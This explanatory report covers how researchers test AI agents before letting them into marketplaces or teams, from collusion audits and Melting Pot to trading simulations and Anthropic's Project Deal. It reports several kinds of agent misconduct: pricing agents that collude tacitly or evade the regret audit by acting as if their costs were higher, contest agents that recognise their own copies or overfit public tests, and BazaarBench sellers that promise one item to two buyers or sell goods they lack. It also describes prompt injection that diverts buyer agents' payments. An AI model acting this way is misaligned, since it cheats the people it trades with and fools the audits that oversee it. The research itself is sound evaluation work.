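*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that uses a seller's own data and doesn't require access to its program. The audit measures the seller's regret, the extra profit it could have earned by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. A seller that competes already charges close to the most profitable price given its rivals' prices, so its regret is low.

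In the two-seller example, an agent earns 10 a week when it and its copy both charge the high price. It would have earned 14 by charging the low price while the copy kept charging the high one, so its regret is 4 a week. The calculation deliberately ignores the punishment that would follow a price cut. Only the threat of that punishment makes the high price worth charging, so leaving it out reveals the collusion.

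The simplest version, best-in-hindsight regret, compares what a seller earned with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. This can miss collusion when prices vary. Suppose a rival charges a high price on half the days and a low price on the rest, and the seller charges £8 on the rival's high-price days and £5 on the others.

| Seller's price | Profit when rival is high | Profit when rival is low | Average |
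|---|---|---|---|
| Always £8 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always £7 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Always £5 | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| £8 on high days, £5 on low days | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The seller earned more than it would have by charging any single price throughout, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. But on the days it charged £8, it could have earned 4 more by charging £7. Calibrated regret includes this loss because it is calculated separately for each price the seller charged, and here it averages 2 a day. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proves that if an algorithm keeps only its best-in-hindsight regret low, a rival can manipulate it into charging more than the competitive price.

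An auditor also has to estimate what the seller would have earned at prices it seldom or never charged. The 2025 version uses the highest calibrated regret consistent with the data. This gives sellers a reason to try other prices occasionally, because more data can make the estimate less pessimistic.

The known loophole, shown by Hartline and colleagues, is that an algorithm can pass by acting as if its costs were higher than they are, because a high price is reasonable for a seller with high costs. An auditor who could check the seller's accounts would be more likely to notice.

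The audit's reliability as an admission test depends on the setting that produced the data. When paired with the partner that always charges low, the grim-trigger agent has a regret of 4 in the first week and none afterwards. That averages 0.04 over 100 weeks, so the agent passes easily. The audit would therefore be more useful during a staged deployment, where the agent meets its real rivals.

Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* describes a later test by Harrington for firms that may have agreed to adopt the same outside supplier's algorithm. If they have, the prices it sets should rise as more firms adopt it, and adopters should on average charge more than other firms. This test could help prove an unlawful agreement, but it isn't designed for programs that learn to collude without one.

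### When harmless pricing fails the test

A strict test could reject harmless agents. A seller may charge more because its costs have risen, and two sellers with the same supplier will often raise their prices together. A competitive seller also reacts when a rival cuts its price, so a tester can't treat every reaction as punishment. The tester can calculate the competitive price exactly in a simulation, where they set the costs and demand, but not in a real market, where nobody knows precisely how much buyers would purchase at each price.

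The regret audit deals with part of this problem, because it tests whether a price was worth charging given the rivals' prices and doesn't count parallel increases as evidence of collusion. Hartline, Long and Zhang also designed it so that the operator of any good algorithm can modify the algorithm to collect the data needed to pass, while losing little profit or time. A seller that collects too little data may fail even though it competes, and the necessary experiments would be harder for a small shop with few sales.

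Another objection is that people may lawfully do what these agents do. A petrol station owner can match the price across the road, so it may seem unfair to forbid a program from doing the same. Riemer and colleagues reply that the law tolerates tacit collusion partly because people find it hard to sustain, and that this reason disappears if software makes it easy. Their reply is persuasive for markets where agents have been shown to collude reliably, but most of the laboratory evidence comes from markets with two or three sellers and is a much weaker guide to a marketplace with fifty.

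A gatekeeper can also act on weaker evidence than a court needs, because refusing an agent is milder than fining a firm and the operator can change the agent and reapply. If refusal still seems too harsh, the market's rules can be changed instead. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) recommends such changes alongside work on the agents themselves.

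## Games that test an agent among unfamiliar partners

The grim-trigger pricing agent looked competitive or collusive depending on its rival. Agents trained to play games pose a similar problem, because those that practise together adapt to each other's habits and may do badly with anyone else. Some researchers therefore score a trained agent among partners it has never met. This is the research method closest to a true admission test, but it has no pass mark, and researchers use it to compare agents rather than to admit or refuse them.

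### Melting Pot

The best-known example is Melting Pot, a collection of simple video games that DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) released in 2021. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes tests that each combine a game world with a test population. The game world is the map, objects and rules. The test population is a group of bots that the designers trained to behave in a particular way, such as cooperating until somebody cheats them. The candidates can practise in the game world for as long as their developers like, but they don't meet the bots until the test, and nobody can train them further once it starts.

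Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, so the cars have to work in both situations. In Melting Pot's visitor mode, the candidates are the minority and often have to notice how the others behave and fit in. In resident mode they are the majority, which tests whether their own way of cooperating still works when a few strangers join. A further test fills every place with copies of one candidate to find out what would happen if everybody behaved as it does.

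The score is the candidates' average reward. If m candidates earn rewards R₁ to Rₘ, it is

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ)/m

The bots' rewards don't count toward the score. To make scores comparable across games, the designers rescale them so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1.

### Sharing an orchard

In one of the games, players earn a point for each apple they eat. An eaten apple can grow back, but the chance depends on how many apples are left within two squares of it.

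| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2.5% | 40 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| None | 0 | Never regrows |

A game in the 2021 version lasts 1,000 steps, so a patch with one apple left may not recover before the game ends, and an empty patch never grows back. A player alone has no reason to eat the last apple in a patch until the game is nearly over, but in a group, someone else may eat the apple that one player spares.

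*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a resident-mode scenario in which five candidates share an orchard with two bots that eat without restraint. Every player has a beam that temporarily removes another player from the game. To score well, the candidates have to leave enough apples for the apple patches to regrow and use the beam on the bots whenever the bots come too close. If the candidates had learned only restraint, the bots would eat the apples they left.

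A greedy agent may do no lasting damage as the only visitor in a careful group. If every player is a copy of it, they strip the orchard and all score badly. Testing only in visitor mode would miss this, as a solo trial did in the invented example of agents sharing a resource.

The agents of 2021 and 2022 learned by trial and error from screen pixels, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. They often did well with their training partners and badly with strangers. Some were trained to maximise the whole group's reward and learned to cooperate with everybody, so selfish bots could exploit them. But only these agents did much better than chance in a game where somebody has to leave the orchard to clean a river.

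In one cooking scenario, an agent that pressed buttons at random scored higher than every trained agent. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the random agent stayed out of the way of bots that already knew how to cook, while the trained agents interfered with them. A newcomer can therefore make a team perform worse by trying to help.

A later contest used Melting Pot to compare entries from 23 teams on 51 unseen scenarios. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results using the organisers' notes on which social abilities each scenario required. For each entry, they estimated the chance of doing well in scenarios that required a given ability, and a base chance for scenarios that did not. The high-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The organisers had reported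 that the winner used rules written by hand for particular game worlds.

These estimates are rough, because few scenarios required some of the abilities and the model predicted several entries poorly. Still, a hand-written script won a contest meant to measure cooperation with strangers. A gatekeeper that publishes its test environment in detail should expect some operators to write agents specifically for it.

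### The Concordia contest

In late 2024, the Concordia contest applied the same method to agents built on language models, using stories instead of video games. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed on the program around the model, such as its memory and the questions it asked the model before acting.

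The agents described their actions in ordinary language, and a program called the game master decided what happened next. There were five kinds of story. Friends chose a pub without knowing which were closed, merchants haggled over fruit, and two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. Contestants on a reality show played a series of cooperation games. Workers decided each day whether to strike. If enough of them struck, the boss would raise everyone's wages, but anyone who went to work earned that day's pay.

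The teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 others. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the worst possible result and 1 is the best. Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline called the "rational agent". A scenario's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower for each of these skills it required: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents outdid the baseline mainly in persuasion, while the weakest agents were especially poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

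The winning agent looked for common ground among the other agents while tracking its own expected profit. The runner-up first worked out what kind of situation it was in and what the others were like, then asked the model to reason as a trusted adviser. The third-place agent rated how much it could lose from each action and chose the one with the smallest expected loss.

Common failures included getting distracted from the task, acting selfishly, and saying one thing but doing another. Smith and colleagues attribute many of these to the language model, which sometimes produced irrelevant text. Current models are far more capable, so the scores don't show what agents can do in 2026. A more durable finding is that several participants' agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. Practice on a known test apparently improved their scores without making them much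 better at cooperating in general.

### Whose gains the score counts

An agent can sometimes raise its own score by doing things that lower its partners' scores. In Coins, a two-player game in Melting Pot, each player has a colour and earns 1 point for picking up any coin. If the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

Suppose 10 coins of each colour appear and the partner picks up only its own colour. A considerate candidate does the same, while an exploitative one collects its own 10 coins and takes 5 of the partner's.

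| Candidate | Candidate's score | Partner's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | – | 10 | 10 |
| Considerate | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Exploiting | 15 | −5 | 10 |

Melting Pot's main score would rank the exploiting candidate first, with 15 points against the considerate candidate's 10. The total ranks the considerate candidate first, but it can also mislead a gatekeeper. The total is 10 with or without the exploiting candidate, so the candidate's marginal effect is 0, even though the partner lost 15 points. A gatekeeper that wants to protect its existing members has to record their scores separately and run the game without the candidate for comparison.

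The designers knew that their score left this out. Agapiou and colleagues wanted one clear measure for comparing training methods across the whole collection of games, and they explain that the total reward would not work because it is always zero in purely competitive games. For practical uses, both Melting Pot papers recommend also measuring the bots' average reward and how equally the bots share it.

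Leibo and colleagues tried both measures. On average, the bots earned more with agents that had trained on the group's reward, and their earnings were usually no less equal. In one game the bots earned far more but slightly less equally, probably because not every bot could find a generous partner. However, the equality measure treats negative rewards as zero, so a bot that lost 5 points would count the same as one that broke even.

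The Concordia organisers mostly chose scenarios in which an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides, so that its own score would indicate how well it cooperated. This works if the scenarios have no loopholes, but some of the hidden ones deliberately included uncooperative partners and chances to exploit others' mistakes. One team treated the contest as purely competitive and built an agent to manipulate others by repeating their stated actions in altered form. Some participants complained that the rankings didn't always match their idea of cooperation.

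Newer benchmarks count both sides' results. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) plays language models against copies of themselves and against other models in two-player games, and reports how often they reach the outcome with the highest combined payoff. It also considers judging an outcome by the worse-off player's result. By that measure, the exploiting candidate in Coins would score −5 and the considerate one 10. The benchmark's three definitions of the common good pick the same best outcome in 90% of its scenarios, so the choice between them usually matters less than counting the partner's result at all. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, measures joint gains separately from competitive success.

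### Who chooses the partners

Exploitation raises a candidate's score only with some partners. If the partner in Coins responds by also taking coins of any colour, each player picks up 10 coins, 5 of them in the other's colour. Each gains 10 points and loses 10, scoring 0. Ignoring the short time before the partner reacts, an exploiting candidate averages 15p, where p is the share of partners that never retaliate. A considerate candidate scores 10 with both kinds of partner, so the exploiting candidate wins if p is above two-thirds. The choice of partners can therefore decide the winner. In a test with 30 partners, the exploiting candidate would win if 21 of them never retaliated and lose if only 19 did.

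*Melting Pot 2.0* lists seven scenarios for the game Coins. In four of them, the partner retaliates, and the candidate does best by taking only coins of its own colour. In the other three, it does best by taking coins of either colour. A candidate would therefore do best overall by working out whether its partner can retaliate and exploiting any partner that can't. Many members of real markets and platforms, such as inexperienced customers, would be unable to retaliate.

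In the Concordia contest, the agents' ranking changed when their partners changed. An agent called MegaMind, which switched between personalities to counter its opponents, came first when the partners were the organisers' bots. When the top five agents and the baseline then played one another, MegaMind came last and the agent that had been fourth won.

Part of this may be chance. The organisers ranked agents with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. MegaMind initially led the eventual winner by 24 points, which corresponds to winning only about 53% of the time. Smith and colleagues also recalculated the rankings with other methods, which put the eventual winner anywhere from second to thirteenth in the first round. In the final, every method agreed on the top three, but the alternatives put MegaMind fourth and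 the baseline last.

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a ranking depends on how much each scenario counts. They respond mainly by adding variety. They trained the bots by machine, which makes new test populations easy to produce, and released Melting Pot openly so other researchers could add their own. The 2022 version has more than 250 scenarios, up from about 85. This variety makes it harder for an agent to succeed with a single strategy, but it doesn't settle how many trusting partners a fair test should include.

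This is less of a problem for a gatekeeper than for a researcher, because the gatekeeper doesn't need a ranking that holds everywhere. A marketplace can copy its current mix of agents and customers, and update the copy as its membership changes. It should probably add some partners that are easier to exploit than its typical member, since members like these have the most to lose. It also has to keep candidates from recognising the test population. One Concordia entry tried to detect copies of itself so that it could cooperate with them, and another changed its strategy depending on whether it thought potential colluders were present. Both finished in the bottom third, but a stronger model might use these tactics more successfully.

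A group's rules can matter as much as its members. *CoopEval* (2026) tests language models in four games where selfish choices leave everyone worse off, and varies the arrangements meant to prevent this. In one version, players meet new partners each round and can see those partners' past behavior. In another, they can agree in advance on payments that depend on each player's actions. An agent might pass in a marketplace that publishes members' records and fail in one that doesn't, so a result from one shouldn't automatically count in the other.

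A high score on ordinary benchmarks is also a poor substitute for this kind of test. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that, across 38 games, models from different companies had become similar in competitive play but still differed in how they cooperated. It argues that certifying agents on their capabilities would therefore miss the dimension that matters most. Whether those differences carry over to conversations with real money at stake still needs testing. More benchmarks are arriving, and the British government's open collection of AI tests already includes the one from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026).

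## Trial marketplaces for buying and selling agents

The merchants in the Concordia contest haggled over imaginary fruit for a score. Since late 2025, researchers have built larger trial marketplaces, where AI agents search, negotiate and pay on behalf of many buyers and sellers. Three are simulations. In the other two, agents traded real people's belongings, which the owners then handed over. None is used to decide which agents may enter a commercial marketplace, but the operator of one could use parts of all five in an admission test.

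### Three hundred restaurants

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulation that Microsoft released in October 2025. Each customer has an assistant agent and each business has a service agent. They communicate through a central server, where an agent can register, ask which actions the market allows, or take one of those actions. The five actions are searching, sending a message, proposing an order at a price, paying, and collecting incoming messages. Only assistant agents search and pay, and only service agents propose orders. To register, an agent supplies a name and a description of its services, and the server admits it without a test.

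The researchers filled the market with invented customers and businesses, 33 and 99 in the smaller version and 100 and 300 in the larger one. In one set of markets the businesses were Mexican restaurants, and in another they were contractors. A customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's gain from an order is

U = V × F − P

where V is what meeting the whole request is worth to the customer, F is 1 if the order meets all of it and 0 otherwise, and P is the price. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the items. A meal that costs $10 on average is therefore worth $20, and a customer who gets it for $9 gains $11. A customer who pays $7 at a restaurant without the live music they asked for loses the full $7. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains over all completed orders, so as a version of W it counts only the buyers.

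With an ordinary keyword search, the leading models of the time did better than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignores the extras. When each assistant in the simulation received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut consumer welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them and got no benefit. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill the agent's working memory and bring in poor offers early. If a gatekeeper showed fewer businesses in each search, that would probably work as well as admitting fewer, and it wouldn't shut any out.

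Poor early offers matter because the assistants rarely waited for better ones. They chose the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues found this pattern in every model they tested. They report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring a contractor.

A single buyer who takes the first adequate offer saves time and may lose little. If most buyers do this, sellers gain more from answering quickly than from cutting prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the general worry that quirks benign in a single agent might compound into results nobody wants.

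The habit also changes how a newcomer affects the market. Suppose ten customers each value a meal at $20 and currently pay $10, so consumer welfare is $100. A new restaurant offers the same meal at $14 and always answers first. If the customers' agents take the first offer, welfare drops to $60. If they compare offers, nobody buys from the newcomer and welfare stays at $100. The restaurant's agent is honest and works properly in both cases, so a gatekeeper would have to test it with realistic buyers to learn which case applies.

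The harm from admitting a dishonest seller also depends heavily on which models represent the buyers, and a marketplace can't assume that all buyers use the most resistant one. In another experiment, some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards, fake reviews, or warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which is text written to look like a command that the agent reading it must obey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the business that used prompt injection.

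As published, Magentic Marketplace compares models and market designs and has no pass mark. It could become an entry test with modest changes. A marketplace would load its own catalogue, run the simulation with and without the candidate agent, and compare the results for buyers and existing sellers between the two runs.

### When agents can see each other's model

In April 2026, *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) introduced a market in which 25 agents trade work. Five agents come from each of five model families, where a family is the models from one developer. In each round, every agent receives tasks, such as analysing data or editing documents, and has to hire another agent to do them. The other agents submit sealed bids. The hiring agent picks one, inspects the finished work, and pays between half and all of the winning bid.

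Trading raised the value of a finished task, minus the computing cost, to 1.58 times what the agents achieved when they did their own tasks. But the agents judged middling work poorly, and they underpaid for 14% of the work that met an adequate standard.

In one variation, each agent could see its counterpart's model family. Trade between families dropped sharply, and neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved. Each agent has 24 possible partners, 20 of them from other families, so agents that favour their own family ignore most of the market. A newcomer built on a model that nobody else uses could do excellent work and still find few customers.

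A gatekeeper has good reason to ask which model an agent runs on, because copies of one model may raise prices together. But Liu and colleagues' result suggests that the gatekeeper should be cautious about sharing the answer with the other members.

Diagon is a tool for comparing market rules and doesn't test candidates for entry, but it does have an entry rule. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and adds a copy of the wealthiest. That rule was tolerable in this market because agents with a record of paying their contractors in full tended to end up richer. When a variation replaced agents six times as fast, the quality of work and the agents' wealth fell severely. One possible reason is that an agent that expects to leave soon gains little from a good reputation. If so, a gatekeeper that expels members too readily could do harm.

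### Promising one tablet to two buyers

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) is the simulation closest to an entry test. The researchers first ran a second-hand market for 30 simulated days with 100 agents, all using the same model. Each agent had an invented personality, something it wanted to buy, and goods drawn from a public sample of eBay listings. The researchers then copied the market as of day 30, switched 20 of the agents to a model under test, and ran the copy for another seven days. Those 20 agents kept their goods and histories, and the other 80 kept the original model. Three starting markets, five tested models and three sets of instructions made 45 runs.

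The ordinary instructions told agents to list only goods they owned and to describe them truthfully. All five models still tried to promise one item to several buyers. One GPT-5.5 seller promised its only tablet to two people. When the researchers added sales targets and deadlines, such attempts rose from 71 to 107 across all runs, although the new instructions did not tell agents to break any rules.

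Either conversation about the tablet looks like an ordinary sale on its own, and the fault appears only when somebody compares the two promises. The platform didn't reserve an item once a seller had accepted an offer, because Wang and colleagues wanted to copy real markets where people arrange sales by message. A marketplace that reserved items automatically would probably prevent most of these failures without testing any agent.

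The third set of instructions told the tested agents to get money out of other traders, for instance by selling things they didn't own. The table shows the share of the tested sellers' deals that the platform recorded as completed even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller said.

| Tested model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
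| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |

A gatekeeper that tested only with ordinary instructions would rank GPT-5.4 second of the five and wouldn't learn how readily the model cheats when an operator asks it to. The low figure for GPT-5.4 mini is also less reassuring than it looks, because that model may have responded little to either set of instructions. It tried to list goods it didn't own 22 times under the ordinary instructions and 22 times under the exploitative ones.

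The platform's own statistics would have revealed very little. The platform counted a deal as completed once both sides confirmed it, and the completion rate fell only from 86% to 83% when the tested agents were told to cheat. Their average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from selling goods they never had. Under Diagon's rule of copying the wealthiest agent, sellers like these could have multiplied.

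Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results, assuming that a buyer who inspected the goods before confirming would notice the problem and refuse them. Average earnings under the exploitative instructions fell to $18.18, compared with $17.65 under the ordinary ones. In this recalculation, reliable inspection removes nearly all the extra profit from cheating. Sellers might adapt, however, for example by shipping their goods, because the simulation has no inspection step for shipped items.

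This design meets most of the requirements for an entry test. The candidate joins a market that already has a history, and the gatekeeper can restart that market from the same day repeatedly. Three of the tested models had also each run one of the starting markets. When one of these models takes control of 20 agents in its own market, almost nothing changes, so that run can serve as the baseline for a market with no newcomer.

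The experiment would still need some changes to serve as an admission test. The tested model controls a fifth of the agents in the market at once, whereas an operator usually applies with one agent. Wang and colleagues ran each combination only once, so luck may have affected individual results. Their main measures cover the tested agents' own deals and earnings, but a gatekeeper would also want to know how the other 80 agents fared.

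### Sixty-nine colleagues and their belongings

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude agents trade their possessions, as Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) recounts. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how much they would pay. Everyone received $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled in a workplace chat channel without consulting their owners. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and afterwards people met to exchange the goods.

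Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, only one of which counted. In two copies, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of running on Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. Participants learned which copy was real and how the copies differed only after answering a survey about all four.

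The researchers compared prices for the same items across the copies. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial because half of all items sold for $12 or less. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus as the seller and $38 with Haiku. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. Because the agents chose which deals to pursue, some of the price difference may come from Opus finding better opportunities.

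The participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily be chance, but the group was too small to rule out that people notice a little.

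A solo test would count skilled bargaining in an agent's favour, and it isn't misconduct, but it moves money from people with weaker agents to people with stronger ones. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $10 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $30. A sale at any price in between creates a combined gain of $20. At $20, each side gains $10. If the seller's stronger agent raises the price to $22.68, the seller gains $12.68 and the buyer $7.32. The total gain doesn't change, as with the exploiting player in Coins, so a gatekeeper has to compare the results of people with strong and weak agents to see the shift.

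Anthropic's estimates also imply a kind of arms race. If the seller and the buyer both move from Haiku to Opus, the two effects nearly cancel and the price rises by only about 23 cents. Each person still has a reason to pay for the stronger model, mostly to avoid losing to others who have it. The extra deals Opus finds may be worth the cost even when everyone has it.

Excluding the stronger agent would be an odd remedy, because its users would lose a useful service. A marketplace might do better to set a minimum bargaining standard for any agent that represents a person, or to tell users what similar items have sold for. If it waited for complaints before doing either, it would probably wait a long time, because the people who lost money thought their deals were fair.

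Some participants had told their agents to bargain hard. This had no significant effect on whether their items sold, or on prices once the researchers adjusted for these sellers' higher asking prices. But in the pricing experiments, one sentence about profitability raised prices considerably. A gatekeeper therefore can't ignore an agent's instructions just because they made little difference in a friendly market.

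### Books for people the agents barely knew

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes the sequel, a more controlled trial. Employees at six offices each brought in a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Each employee's agent then went onto a trading floor to find them a book they would enjoy. Chen and colleagues report 201 participants.

Each person also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared this ranking with the agent's guess. The two rankings agreed on the order of 61% of pairs of books. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, but random guessing would get 50%.

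The agents traded well given how little they knew about participants' preferences. According to Chen and colleagues, participants' outcomes scored 0.55 on their own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable, and 85% of the shortfall came from agents representing their preferences imprecisely. If the causes are additive, perfect knowledge of those preferences would have raised the score to about 0.84, and perfect trading only to about 0.60. The same problem had appeared in Project Deal, where an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

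Magentic Marketplace can't reveal this weakness because it gives each assistant a full description of what the customer wants. An entry test for agents that represent people should start with the agent interviewing a customer. The customer could be a volunteer or a simulation that answers as briefly and vaguely as people do, and the tester would score the final purchase against preferences the agent was never shown.

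Chen and colleagues cite Project Swap as a live marketplace that combined tests of the agents with rules on registration, rate limits and failed deals. Such rules cover problems that a test may miss. Registration records which agents are trading. A rate limit caps how often an agent can send messages or offers, which would restrain a seller that tried to reach every buyer first. A rule on failed deals settles what happens when one side backs out or can't deliver, so it could penalize a seller for promising the same tablet twice.

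Anthropic later re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, an agent's model affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did.

### New rules, different winners

How much a stronger agent earns also depends on what the market pays for. Chen and colleagues simulated a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out according to what later happens. Claude agents read the news for the traders, and the market paid a monitor to supply evidence. When the monitor earned money only for new evidence, traders with Claude Sonnet made 12.5 more units of simulated profit per run than traders with the weaker Claude Haiku. When it earned money for every report, the gap shrank to 2.9, which is small enough to be chance.

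Payment per report narrowed the gap between strong and weak agents, but in a version with simpler programmed traders it also made the market less accurate. It encouraged the monitor to report the same evidence repeatedly, and the average number of contracts settled wrongly rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per run. A gatekeeper that cared only about equality between strong and weak agents would still have chosen this rule.

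A second experiment in the same paper tested a rule under which the market collected orders and carried them out together at a single price, so that traders gained nothing by arriving a moment earlier. Among the simpler traders, the slow ones went from an average loss of 3.4 to an average gain of 9.2 under this rule. With Claude agents, the rule still improved the market as a whole but no longer protected the slow traders, so the result of testing a rule depends on which agents take part.

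A marketplace that changes how it ranks search results, pays for information or discloses members' identities may therefore need to test its agents again, as European trading firms must when an exchange changes its systems. But retesting every member would be expensive. It may be cheaper to try the new rule in a simulated market first, which is what Diagon and Magentic Marketplace do best, and then retest only the kinds of agent whose results changed.

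### Simulated strangers and friendly volunteers

Simulated traders pursue the goals their designers set, and they often fail to learn what real traders would soon discover. Agents in Magentic Marketplace don't adapt to the outcomes of earlier deals, so no seller learned that answering first helped more than lowering the price. Real operators would notice within days and redesign their agents to answer faster. The simulation may therefore understate the harm from buyers' habit of favoring the first answer.

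Real customers also try things a designer may not have thought of. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at the Wall Street Journal talked a shop agent into giving away its whole stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. An agent that had practised only with polite simulated shoppers might well have passed its test despite this weakness.

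The trials with real people have a different weakness. The participants in Project Deal were volunteers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and they traded with colleagues using money the company gave them. One asked for a gentle approach because "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Among strangers, a stronger agent might press its advantage further, but people spending their own money might check prices more carefully and notice a bad deal.

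Every agent in Project Deal ran on a Claude model, so the trial couldn't show whether agents from rival developers would avoid one another as they did in Diagon. A public marketplace would include agents from different developers, along with people who trade for themselves.

A gatekeeper could combine the two approaches. It would interview consenting customers once, record what they want, and then run the market many times with and without the candidate, much as Anthropic re-ran the trading floors in Project Swap. This would give a controlled comparison based on real preferences. Customers still couldn't haggle, complain or leave for another marketplace during the runs, so the gatekeeper would have to learn about those reactions from a small staged deployment. Liu and colleagues also regard field trials with platform operators and the people agents represent as an important next step.

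## Experiments that add an AI to a human team

The agents in the trial marketplaces bargained for people who mostly did not intervene. In a workplace, an agent works alongside people, who may change how they work once it arrives. Employers also have an advantage over marketplaces in testing agents, because they often have many similar teams. An employer can give the agent to some teams, chosen at random, and compare their average results with those of the teams without it. The difference estimates the agent's marginal effect.

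An agent may join a team as an extra member or take a person's place, so the employer still has to decide what "without the agent" means. Two laboratory experiments replaced people with programs and got opposite results.

### Bots that sometimes chose at random

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people online for a colouring game played on networks of 20 positions. Players chose one of three colours, could switch at any time, and saw only their immediate neighbours' colours. The group won if it got every connected pair onto different colours within five minutes. A group could get stuck when every player already had the best available colour but a clash remained somewhere, and then somebody had to make a choice that looked worse at first.

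In some games, three bots replaced three people. The bots normally picked the colour with the fewest clashes, but in some versions they chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers put the bots in the best-connected positions, the least-connected ones or random ones.

Groups of 20 people solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. When bots held the best-connected positions and chose at random 10% of the time, groups solved 17 of 20 games, and the median time fell to 103.1 seconds. None of the other eight combinations of bot position and randomness clearly beat people alone. Bots that never chose at random made the people around them more rigid too, so groups stayed stuck for longer. Bots that chose at random 30% of the time unsettled the whole network.

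The benefit appeared in one of nine combinations, each with only 20 games, so it could have been luck. But a test of all the conditions together also found a difference, and the benefit appeared again with 340 new players who knew they were playing with bots.

A solo test that counted clashes would have favoured the bot that never chose at random. Asking the players would not have helped either, because the more randomly the bots behaved, the less satisfied the players were with their neighbours.

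### A better player that made its team worse

In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) replaced people with a more capable program, and team performance fell. In a Harvard Business Review interview, *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024), Kogut describes how 110 two-person teams played 12 rounds of a video game about collecting ingredients. Two teams at a time shared a screen and had to avoid bumping into each other. After six rounds, the game's built-in automated player replaced one member of some teams.

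Playing alone, the program collected 7.5 ingredients a round, compared with 6.4 for people, and only 3% of people collected more than it did. But in the first round after the change, teams with the program collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept their members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* attributes the loss partly to people being worse at anticipating their teammates' movements and colliding more often.

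Any new teammate can disrupt a routine, so the experiment also included new human members. According to Kogut, only the automated player disrupted the neighboring all-human team as well as its own. The all-human team's losses contributed as much to the pair's overall decline as those of the team with the automated player.

Teams with highly skilled players did slightly better with the program. Kogut therefore suggests that companies start by pairing AI with their most skilled workers. This may be a sensible way to introduce an agent, but a test run this way would overstate how well an average team would do with it.

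### The better of the two alone

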